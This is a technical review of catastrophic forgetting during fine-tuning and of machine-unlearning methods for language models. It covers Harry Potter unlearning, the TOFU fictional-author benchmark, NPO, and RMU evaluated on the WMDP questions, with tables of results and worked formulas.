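In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured how much about 30 language models had forgotten by giving each one and its parent model the same questions from 12 public tests. They argue that average scores are the wrong measure of forgetting, because learning the name of one president does not make up for forgetting another.

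Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 67 afterwards. Its score has dropped by only three points, but it may have got ten questions wrong that it previously got right, and seven right that it previously got wrong. Harmon and colleagues count the ten as forgetting and the seven as gains.

Some of the ten may have been lucky guesses. If each question has four options, a model that guesses is wrong three times for every time it is right, so 30 wrong answers suggest about ten lucky ones. After training the model gets 33% of questions wrong, so about 3.3 of the lucky answers should turn wrong by chance. The corrected forgetting is 10 − 3.3 = 6.7%. In general, with k options and accuracies a_before and a_after, it is

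F_true = F − [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after),

or zero if this is negative, where F is the uncorrected share. The correction assumes that the two models guess independently. A fine-tuned model probably repeats many of its parent's guesses, in which case the formula subtracts too much and understates forgetting.

The table gives the lowest and highest corrected results for each kind of training, as percentages of all questions, averaged over subject categories.

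| Training | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

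The median model forgot 8.2%, and 17 of the 31 models gained more answers than they lost. Random variation between runs explains little of this, since Intellect-2, which hardly differs from its parent, lost only 1.3%. Three models lost more than 15%. OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, lost the most, at 28.8%, although its parent had truly known the answers to only about 54.5% of the questions.

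Larger models usually forgot less. After instruction tuning, forgetting was 13.0% in the three-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder and 8.4% in the 32-billion version. Harmon and colleagues note that an earlier study by Luo and colleagues found the opposite trend among models of one to seven billion weights, so larger size may not always reduce forgetting.

### What reduces the damage

Since networks can learn old and new material together, one remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old data into the new training data. However, most developers who fine-tune someone else's model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that the model can generate a substitute. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a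 clinical trial report, an account of the Cinderella story and some Python code.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. During this training, they penalized any difference between the model's next-token probabilities on the generated text and those of the original model. The penalty almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether they applied it to the generated text or to another model's public pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on that public data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn another new kind of text.

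Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model of six million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, and it could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, although the same model trained on 20 tokens per weight could. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per weight, so it probably has spare capacity, but developers train some small models on tens of thousands of tokens per weight.

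Self-generated replay can preserve the knowledge a developer wants to remove, a problem Marek and colleagues had no reason to consider. A model that knows an unwanted subject will sometimes write about it, and the penalty then protects that knowledge along with everything else. The developer would first have to filter the subject out of the generated text.

Changing the learning rate requires no old data. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the harm one training step does to old tasks is at most roughly

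C × learning rate × √(current training loss),

where C is a constant. The reason is that a high loss permits a large gradient, and the weights move by the learning rate times the gradient. Their method, FINCH, divides the learning rate by the square root of the recent loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. Training thus begins cautiously, when the text is least familiar, and speeds up later.

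One of their experiments is close to training on replacement answers, because it taught models invented facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The last column is the average change across four tests of general ability, including MMLU.

| Method | Accuracy on the authors | Change on MMLU | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 | −9.6 |
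| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 83.5% | −14.3 | −5.4 |
| LoRA (training small added matrices) | 82.3% | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did a lot of damage here even though the dataset has only 4,000 questions and answers. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can therefore still cause large losses, especially if the data contradicts or extends what the model has learned. Over six combinations of model and task, ordinary fine-tuning lowered these averages by a total of 61.9 points and FINCH lowered them by 3.9, which is 93% less. The largest model tested had eight billion weights, so it is unclear how well FINCH would work on a much larger one.

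Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is simpler but less dependable. It made Prashant and colleagues' results worse, by an average of 15.7 points on Qwen3-4B, and Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting. However, Abro and Tahir used it to recover about three quarters of the lost performance.

### Whether the lost abilities are still there

A wrong answer after fine-tuning may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, hold that a model in effect infers which task a prompt poses. On their view fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data, and leaves the other abilities in place. One can write this as

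P(right answer) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(right answer | task, prompt),

where the sum runs over the tasks that the prompt might pose. Suppose that a model gets 80% of history questions right when it treats them as history questions, and none when it treats them as requests for code. If fine-tuning on code lowers the chance of the correct reading from 90% to 20%, accuracy falls from 72% to 16%, although the model has lost no history.

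If fine-tuning leaves an ability intact but makes the model misread the task, a prompt that makes the task clear should bring the ability back. Harmon and colleagues found this in versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in code. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might add code to its reply or put the answer inside the code. When tested without examples, these models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. With a few worked examples in the prompt, measured forgetting was between 6.4% and 8.0%. The weights were the same in both tests, which means that much of the apparent loss came from the form of the answers.

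Some of the worst results may reflect answers in the wrong form rather than lost knowledge. Models trained on code reasoning sometimes gave a number where the test required the letter of an option. OpenMath2 got wrong more than half of the mathematics questions that its parent model had truly known, which would be strange for a model trained on mathematics unless it often failed to answer in the required form.

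But worked examples did not restore everything, and a model near its capacity seems to actually overwrite old knowledge. Two newer methods recover more, though neither is a clean test of Kotha and colleagues' view.

Abro and Tahir subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference in each weight matrix into patterns ordered by strength. They keep the strong patterns, which mostly encode the new task, and discard the many weak ones as training noise. Where fine-tuning had lowered a score by at least three points, this regained 80.9% of the loss on average, while the model kept 97.3% of its performance on the new task. The method uses the original weights, so the recovered ability may have come from them. Still, the result shows that the new task hardly needed the part of the update that did most of the harm.

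*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the model's internal state on general questions. Another network generates that small network from how the model's activations have shifted. On models fine-tuned for subjects outside its training data, the method reached 93.4% of the original models' general score and kept 99.5% of the specialized score. The added network has only about ten million weights, 0.13% of the model's size, so it is very unlikely to have supplied the general abilities on its own. But the method was trained on general questions with correct answers, so the added network may have learned to supply the small part that was missing.

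The evidence therefore supports Kotha and colleagues' explanation for part of the loss, particularly where a model has stopped following the requested format. This is a problem for developers who fine-tune a model to remove knowledge, because if fine-tuning leaves unrelated abilities recoverable, it probably leaves unwanted knowledge recoverable for the same reason.

### How often the damage occurs, and where

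Lizzo and Heck's claim that fine-tuning often causes the loss of unrelated abilities is accurate if any clear loss counts. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, and 13 of the 14 resulting models scored at least three points lower than their originals on at least one of nine unrelated tests. Every model that Harmon and colleagues examined also got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

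"Catastrophic" is too strong for most of these cases. Of Abro and Tahir's 126 test scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than three. Only four fell by more than 20 points. Some losses were enormous, though, such as Qwen3.5-4B's drop from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the model was trained on medical questions. Remedies such as replay and FINCH also show that much of the damage comes from how developers fine-tune and can be avoided.

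Fine-tuning can remove abilities that developers did not choose to remove, and the losses vary by subject. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, the model lost the ability to answer 25.3% of the questions in a category made up of sports and film recommendations, but 5.9% of those in science and technology. QwQ-32B, which was trained for reasoning, lost the ability to answer 15.7% of the questions in the first category. In mathematics it lost 1.5% and gained 22.5%.

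Fine-tuning a model to forget one subject risks damaging its knowledge of all the others. An average score can hide this damage, since gains on some tests can offset losses on others. The developer therefore has to compare individual answers from before and after fine-tuning, including answers on subjects that seem unrelated to the one being removed.

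## Unlearning Harry Potter and 200 fictional authors

Unlearning methods are designed to make fine-tuning selective, either by choosing better replacement answers or by reversing the training loss on the forget set. An experiment on the Harry Potter books made the replacement approach well known, and a set of 200 fictional authors became the usual test for the other methods.

### Estimating what an ignorant model would write

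In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. They explain why simply reversing the loss works badly. When Harry introduces himself with "My name is", the next word is "Harry". Lowering the probability of that word mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". The same problem affects most words in a novel, because the model predicts them from its general knowledge of English. Even when a word depends on the books, reversing the loss may only replace one fact from them with another. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" leaves "Hermione" as the most likely answer.

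They therefore trained the model on replacement answers. To choose these answers, they tried to estimate what a model that had never read the books would predict for every token in the text. They call this the generic prediction, and they combined two ways of estimating it.

One way uses a reinforced model, a copy of the original that they trained further on the books. This copy brings up the novels at the slightest excuse. Given "His best friends were", with no mention of Harry, it continues with Ron and Hermione. A language model gives every token a score before it turns the scores into probabilities, and tokens whose scores rise after the extra training are probably tied to the books. The formula lowers those scores:

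v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline).

Here v_baseline and v_reinforced are the scores from the original and reinforced models, and α was 5. Suppose that "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "Tom" scores 8 and 7. The score for "Ron" drops to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and "Tom" stays at 8, so "Tom" becomes the generic prediction. Without the maximum, "Tom" would rise to 13 only because the reinforced model gives it a lower score.

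The formula fails if the extra training raises the score of "Hermione" and lowers that of "Ron", because it then leaves the score of "Ron" unchanged and the model may predict "Ron". It also has little effect where the original model is already nearly certain, because further training hardly changes the scores.

The other method replaces names. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. They put the substitutes into the text, recorded the original model's predictions for it, and trained the model to make those predictions on the unaltered text. The model learns to continue a sentence about Harry Potter as it would continue one about an unknown character named Jon.

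If Harry says "my name is Harry", the training answer replaces the name with "Jon", although the model has just read that the speaker is Harry. Eldan and Russinovich found that this made the model inconsistent, so they left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the reinforced model with three passes through the books (2.1 million tokens) and synthetic discussions of them (one million tokens).
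2. Run the original model on the text with substituted names.
3. Run the reinforced model on the unaltered text, and use the formula to lower the scores that it raises.
4. Take the highest-scoring token at each position as the new answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the unaltered text with these answers, for roughly 150 steps.

In one passage, the characters point their wands into every corner of a room. After "They directed their", the new training answer is "gaze".

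Meta used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model. Eldan and Russinovich report that the fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, but they also describe it as half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. Neither figure seems to include training the reinforced model, which probably took about as long. Even at five GPU-hours in total, unlearning would need less than 1/30,000 of the GPU time used for pretraining.

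### What the model lost and what it kept

Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's familiarity with the books by having it complete 300 prompts based on passages from them. GPT-4 then judged how much familiarity each completion revealed, and details unique to the books counted five times as much as typical themes such as wizards. They also used 30 prompts to measure how much probability the model gave to words from the books.

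| Measure | Original | After 20 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Probability of words from the books | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.0% | 43.1% | 41.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.7% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 80.7% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 66.3% | 67.6% | 65.7% |
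| Average of all seven general tests | 61.9% | 61.9% | 60.5% |

The first 20 steps removed 86% of the familiarity and barely lowered the general average. Nearly all of the 1.4-point drop in that average came in the next 100 steps, which removed most of the remaining familiarity. The substituted names and the formula both mattered. With substituted names alone, the model could reach the same familiarity score, but its average on the general tests fell by about three points. With the formula alone, the model still named Harry's best friends.

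The unlearned model still produced a few details from Harry Potter, such as Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their tests might miss knowledge that a determined user could extract, and they published the model so that others could look for any that remained.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the unlearned model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity with the books was 77% lower than the original model's, and it was also lower in Spanish and Russian. But they suspected that the measure favored the unlearning method, because a high familiarity score requires the model to write the books' special terms, which the fine-tuning had trained it not to do.

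Lynch and colleagues asked the models trivia questions about the Harry Potter books. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when choosing between two answers, and better when writing a short answer. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the models' internal activations. On easy questions, the classifiers worked as well for the unlearned model as for the original.

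So the fine-tuning mostly changed how the model continues stories and left much of its knowledge of the plot in place.

The model had also lost some knowledge of English mythology and of the production of the Harry Potter films. It is hard to tell how much of this is collateral damage, because a model never trained on the books might also have less knowledge of the films. Finding out would require retraining Llama-2-7B without the books, and Eldan and Russinovich lacked Meta's training data and, presumably, the 184,000 GPU-hours this would take.

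### Authors who do not exist

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the comparison practical by inventing the knowledge to be removed. Their dataset, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), contains 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers had GPT-4 write the biographies. In an early version, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their book titles were full of words like "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details.

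TOFU fine-tunes Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because no pretraining data mentions these authors, the retrained model is the pretrained model fine-tuned only on questions about the remaining authors. A developer who faced this problem in practice could repeat the fine-tuning. TOFU is meant to imitate a harder case, in which a private person appears in a single article in the pretraining data.

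To find out what a model knows about an author, Maini and colleagues compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers. For a question q, the truth ratio is

R = [average over wrong answers â of p(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / p(ã | q)^(1/|ã|).

The numerator averages the probabilities of five wrong answers, and ã is a paraphrase of the right one. The exponents correct for length, where |ã| is the number of tokens in ã. One question asks for the main genre of the author Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. If a model assigns the wrong answers an average per-token probability of 0.2 and the paraphrased right answer 0.5, the truth ratio is 0.4. A model that has no information about her should produce a ratio closer to 1. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A model may stop producing that wording and still assign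 the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

Forget quality compares these ratios with those of the retrained model. The evaluator calculates R for every question in the forget set with both models, then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of questions with a ratio below each value. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test converts this gap into the forget quality, a p-value that gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Above 0.05, the difference between the models is not statistically significant at the usual level. A model trained on all the data has a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when 10% of the authors are to be forgotten.

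A model can score badly by forgetting too little or too much, which suits a definition of unlearning based on the retrained model. The test is much weaker for small forget sets. With 400 questions, a gap of about 10 percentage points is enough to fail, while with the 40 questions in the 1% set, a model can differ by almost 30 points and still pass. High forget quality means only that this test found no clear difference from the retrained model, not that a certain share of the knowledge is gone.

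Model utility measures how much of its other knowledge a model keeps after unlearning. Maini and colleagues test each model on the retained fictional authors, real authors and general facts, with three measures for each, and take the harmonic mean of the nine results. This mean drops sharply if any result is bad. Eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

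### Reversing the loss

Let ℓ_F be a model's average training loss on the forget set and ℓ_R its average loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent minimizes

L = −ℓ_F.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on retained examples:

L = −ℓ_F + ℓ_R.

Maini and colleagues tried both, along with two other methods. One combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. The other trained the model to answer that it doesn't know. On the 1% forget set, none of the four raised Llama-2-7B's forget quality above 0.01. On the larger sets, some models reached high forget quality but had become useless. Some wrote gibberish after only two passes through the forget set, including one that ended an answer about a writer's future plans with "running running running".

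Gradient difference worked better than plain ascent, but it still harmed other knowledge, especially knowledge similar to the forget set. When Maini and colleagues used it to remove 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, the model's answers about the retained authors, which the method was supposed to protect, deteriorated sharply. Answers about real authors deteriorated less, and answers about general facts hardly changed.

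Gradient ascent does so much harm because its loss has no lower bound. The loss for one answer is log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Halving p from 0.000002 to 0.000001 lowers the loss as much as halving it from 0.5 to 0.25. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

Gradient ascent pushes harder as the old answer becomes less likely. When the model chooses between two answers, the push on the old answer's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The push is only 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the old answer, but almost 1 when that answer is nearly gone. Adding a retain term, as gradient difference does, does not solve this. In the two-weight model from the opening section, suppose that a small disturbance lowers w₂ slightly, since ascent cannot start from a perfect fit.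 Under gradient difference, both weights then fall without limit. By the time w₂ has fallen by 10, w₁ has fallen by 6.2 and ruined the retain answer. If the retain example counts ten times as much, w₁ falls by only about 1.0. The retain term reduces the damage, but the developer still has to decide when to stop.

### Slowing the ascent

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss that pushes less as the model forgets. They adapted it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) has no better answers and treats every answer in the forget set as a worse one. It minimizes

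L = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + (p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x))^β),

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the old answer y to question x, and p₀(y | x) is the original model's probability. The constant β controls how quickly the push weakens. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, but multiplied for each example by

W = 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p₀^β).

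W starts at 1 and approaches zero as the old answer becomes much less likely than it was. The table gives the push on the old answer's score when there are two possible answers, β = 1, and the old answer's original probability is 0.99.

| Current probability of the old answer | Push from gradient ascent | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
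| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

NPO never completely stops changing the weights, but Zhang and colleagues proved that it changes them much more slowly than gradient ascent in a simple setting, a logistic classifier whose forget examples have little in common. The distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the distance grows tenfold under gradient ascent, while NPO adds only about as much as it did between 10 and 100 steps. This matters because the harm to other abilities grows roughly with the square of the distance, at least for small changes. If β is close to zero, NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

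Experiments on TOFU agreed with the theory. On the 1% forget set, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. The best stopping point varied without a clear pattern. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau. On the 5% forget set, only versions of NPO had a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% set, only NPO with a retain term managed this while largely preserving the model's utility. Models trained this way gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to say it about common knowledge too.

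Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that the retain term also improved forgetting. On the 10% set, forget quality rose as they increased the term's weight from 0 to 2, then fell when they raised it to 5. They suggest that training on retained authors preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts. A retrained model would also write a well-formed answer with the wrong facts.

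With a larger retain weight, the method even forgot 50% and 90% of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and a utility above 0.55. These results are an impressive test of stability but not a practical use of unlearning. To remove 50% of the authors, the method made ten passes through 2,000 forget questions. Retraining needed only five passes through the other 2,000 questions, so it would have taken less compute.

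Their main comparison also makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because it evaluates each one at the point in training where its forget quality was highest. A developer without a retrained model couldn't find that point. This matters less for NPO, which stays near its best result, than for gradient ascent.

### Better scores on TOFU

TOFU has since become the field's "de facto testbed" (*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, 2025). Later methods do better on it than those of Maini and colleagues. One, from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), uses an assistant model to change the original model's word scores, much as Eldan and Russinovich's formula does. It reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set. On the larger sets, its answers overlapped with the true ones about as much as a retrained model's did, whereas rival methods mostly produced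 nonsense.

Results from 2026 show further progress, though on different scales. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested a range of methods on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The methods averaged about 0.75 for both forgetting and retention, and about 0.90 with an additional procedure. Smaller models tended to forget too much and lose more of what they should have kept.

*BLADE* (2026) reports that only two methods, BLADE and PDU, consistently reduced the probability of the old answers to 0.01 or less in a three-billion-parameter model while preserving its utility. But near-zero probability is a questionable aim. A retrained model would probably give these answers a higher probability, since parts of them, such as the author's name, are easy to guess from the question. Before any fine-tuning on TOFU, Llama-2-7B's answers already had an overlap score of 0.36 with the correct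 ones, out of a maximum of 1. A model that gives the right answer almost no probability may therefore have learned to avoid it.

The Microsoft Research study *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models that seem to have forgotten facts on standard tests can still disclose them under varied questioning. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that this questioning succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests.

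This also weakens a common way of classifying the methods, by whether they remove knowledge or suppress it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists gradient ascent and NPO among the methods intended to remove knowledge, and training on wrong answers or refusals as suppression. It adds that, according to recent findings, many of the methods intended for removal may only suppress knowledge in practice.

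### Forgetting outdated code

TOFU's fictional authors have little to do with anything else a model knows. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried unlearning on something more closely tied to useful knowledge. Software libraries sometimes replace old functions, as when PyTorch replaced torch.norm with torch.linalg.norm. Models trained on old code keep recommending the old functions, which may eventually stop working.

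They took a list of 145 such replacements in eight Python libraries from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, and collected real code that called the new functions. They used only cases in which the model wrote the outdated function in at least one of five attempts. For the retain examples, they looked at the model's other completions of the same code and chose the one with the most frequent function that wasn't outdated.

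They compared eight unlearning methods on three coding models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has three billion weights. The first two columns give the share of completions that use the outdated function and the share that use its current replacement. Similarity compares the model's completions of unrelated code before and after unlearning. The last column gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a general programming test.

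| Method | Outdated function | Current function | Similarity on unrelated code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | 19.6% | – | 51.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 54.9% | 42.7% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 96.3% | 51.2% |
| Ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 4.0% | 13.4% | 71.8% | 50.6% |
| Random answers | 0.0% | 0.1% | 15.8% | 0.6% |
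| Preference for "I don't know" | 10.7% | 27.6% | 93.8% | 47.0% |
| NPO | 13.1% | 27.4% | 93.0% | 53.1% |
| SimNPO (NPO without the original model as reference) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 49.6% | 41.5% |
| PROD (moving probability to other tokens) | 12.9% | 14.8% | 78.1% | 45.7% |

Gradient ascent, random answers and SimNPO almost eliminated the model's use of outdated functions, but they also eliminated most of its use of current ones and made it worse at programming. Training on random answers removed the outdated functions most completely, but it practically destroyed the model.

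Gradient ascent and gradient difference differ only in the retain term, so comparing them shows what that term does. With the retain term, the model used the current functions nine times as often and solved almost as many problems as before, but it also wrote the outdated functions in 5.4% of completions instead of 2.1%. The effect carried over to code that Liu and colleagues had not used for unlearning, where gradient difference left outdated functions in 5.1% of completions.

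The damage varied between models. Gradient ascent lowered StarCoder2's use of current functions only slightly, from 13.6% to 12.8%, and raised DeepSeek-Coder's from 16.2% to 18.0%. SimNPO and random answers lowered it in all three models. Some functions were also harder to forget than others. After gradient difference, Qwen2.5-Coder still wrote outdated SciPy functions in 19.5% of completions, compared with 6.3% for PyTorch. Functions that became outdated after a model's training data ended were especially hard to forget, which makes sense because the model had only seen them as the recommended choice.

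Gradient difference did poorly on TOFU but gave the best overall balance here. One likely reason is that these retain examples also serve as replacement answers, showing the model what else it could write in the same place. As Liu and colleagues describe it, their version of NPO has no retain term, so its weaker forgetting here doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose most successful version had one.

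Liu and colleagues also tested a model-editing method that trains the model to write one particular replacement for each outdated function. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder's use of the current functions to 88.0%, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 51.8% to 4.3%. The retain examples in gradient difference probably disrupted the model less because it had written them itself.

### How far a retain term can protect a model

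The forget and retain losses often call for opposite changes to the same weights. Ren and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues that limits this conflict. Let g_r and g_f be the gradients of the retain and forget losses. The method scales both to length 1 and subtracts one from the other:

g = g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖.

The developer then changes the weights by a small step in the direction −g. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the retain loss falls and the forget loss rises, both at rates proportional to 1 − cos θ. If the step is small enough, neither loss can move in the wrong direction. But if the gradients point the same way, g is zero, and no small change in the weights can worsen the model on the forget set without also worsening it on the retain set.

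This guarantee covers only the examples in the retain set. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for damage beyond the standard tests. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the test questions, all of which the original model could answer. Typical losses may be far smaller, but good results on a few fixed tests evidently do not rule out serious damage elsewhere.

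Choosing the retain set is therefore a large part of the work. Maini and colleagues suggest using data similar in meaning to the forget set, because they found that unlearning harmed performance most on such data. They also expect a suitable retain set to be hard to find outside an artificial test. To remove a private address, a developer might use other people's addresses as the retain set. For a subject such as virology, the most useful retain examples are also the most likely to preserve the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

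The damage that Lizzo and Heck attribute to fine-tuning is therefore a problem for unlearning too. Unlearning by gradient ascent without a retain term can do more harm than many ordinary kinds of fine-tuning. A retain term reduces the collateral damage considerably, and in the best results on Qwen2.5-Coder it prevented nearly all the damage that Liu and colleagues measured. But ordinary fine-tuning also does less harm when the developer trains on old data too, so this protection is not unique to unlearning.

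## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and testing whether it is gone

The forget set for the Harry Potter books or TOFU's fictional authors can include all the text to be forgotten. For a subject such as hacking or virology, it can only be a sample, so a developer has to unlearn the sample and then test whether the model has also forgotten the rest of the subject.

### The WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a sample and a test that researchers still use. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has about 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions to test their filtered models.

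A public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, so Li and colleagues sorted facts into three levels. The lowest is ordinary science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. The highest is directly dangerous, and the test leaves it out. The questions cover the level in between, such as expert virology, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge would also lack most of the dangerous kind. The researchers partly checked this assumption with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open model, scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

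Li and colleagues think a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to be dangerous, but later experiments have cast doubt on this. They do not think a high score makes a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It is a kind of fine-tuning, but its loss depends on the model's internal activations and ignores the words the model writes. It works as follows:

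1. Choose a layer of the model and draw a random direction u, a vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout.
2. On hazardous text, train the model to move the layer's activation for every token toward c·u, where the number c sets how long the target vector is.
3. On ordinary text, train the model to keep the layer's activations close to those of an untouched copy.
4. Change only the weights in that layer and the two before it, and alternate between biology and computer security.

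With h(t) for the activation at token t and h₀(t) for its original value, the loss is

L = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over ordinary tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where α sets how much the ordinary text counts. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A word in a virology paper with the activation (3, 1) adds (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58 to the loss. Another word, with the activation (−2, 4), adds 80. Training moves both toward (6, 8). If it succeeded completely, the two words would have the same activation, and the later layers could no longer tell them apart. Li and colleagues also found that later layers have trouble processing unusually long activations.

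Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss cannot fall below zero, so training can reduce it only so far.

The hazardous biology text came from the scientific papers behind the test questions, and the computer security text came from GitHub. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions themselves, because they wanted a method that generalizes from a sample to the whole subject. They had collected harmless text on biology and computing to use as the retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles, because text too similar to the forget set retaught the model the unwanted knowledge.

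They left chemistry alone, because they were less sure that removing this knowledge would be worth the cost to the model's other abilities.

### Scores before and after

The table compares RMU with three earlier unlearning methods. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% | 7.33 | 63.7% | 44.0% |
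| with LLMU | 44.7% | 1.00 | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| with SCRUB | 51.2% | 1.43 | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| with SSD | 40.7% | 5.48 | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| with RMU | 57.1% | 7.10 | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Yi-34B | 72.6% | 7.65 | 75.3% | 49.7% |
| with RMU | 70.6% | 7.59 | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2% | 8.30 | 74.8% | 52.0% |
| with RMU | 67.1% | 8.17 | 34.0% | 30.8% |

Random guessing gives a score of 25%. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr's advantage over guessing in biology and lowered its MMLU score by one point. SCRUB, the best of the earlier methods in biology, removed about half of Zephyr's original advantage and left the model hardly able to hold a conversation.

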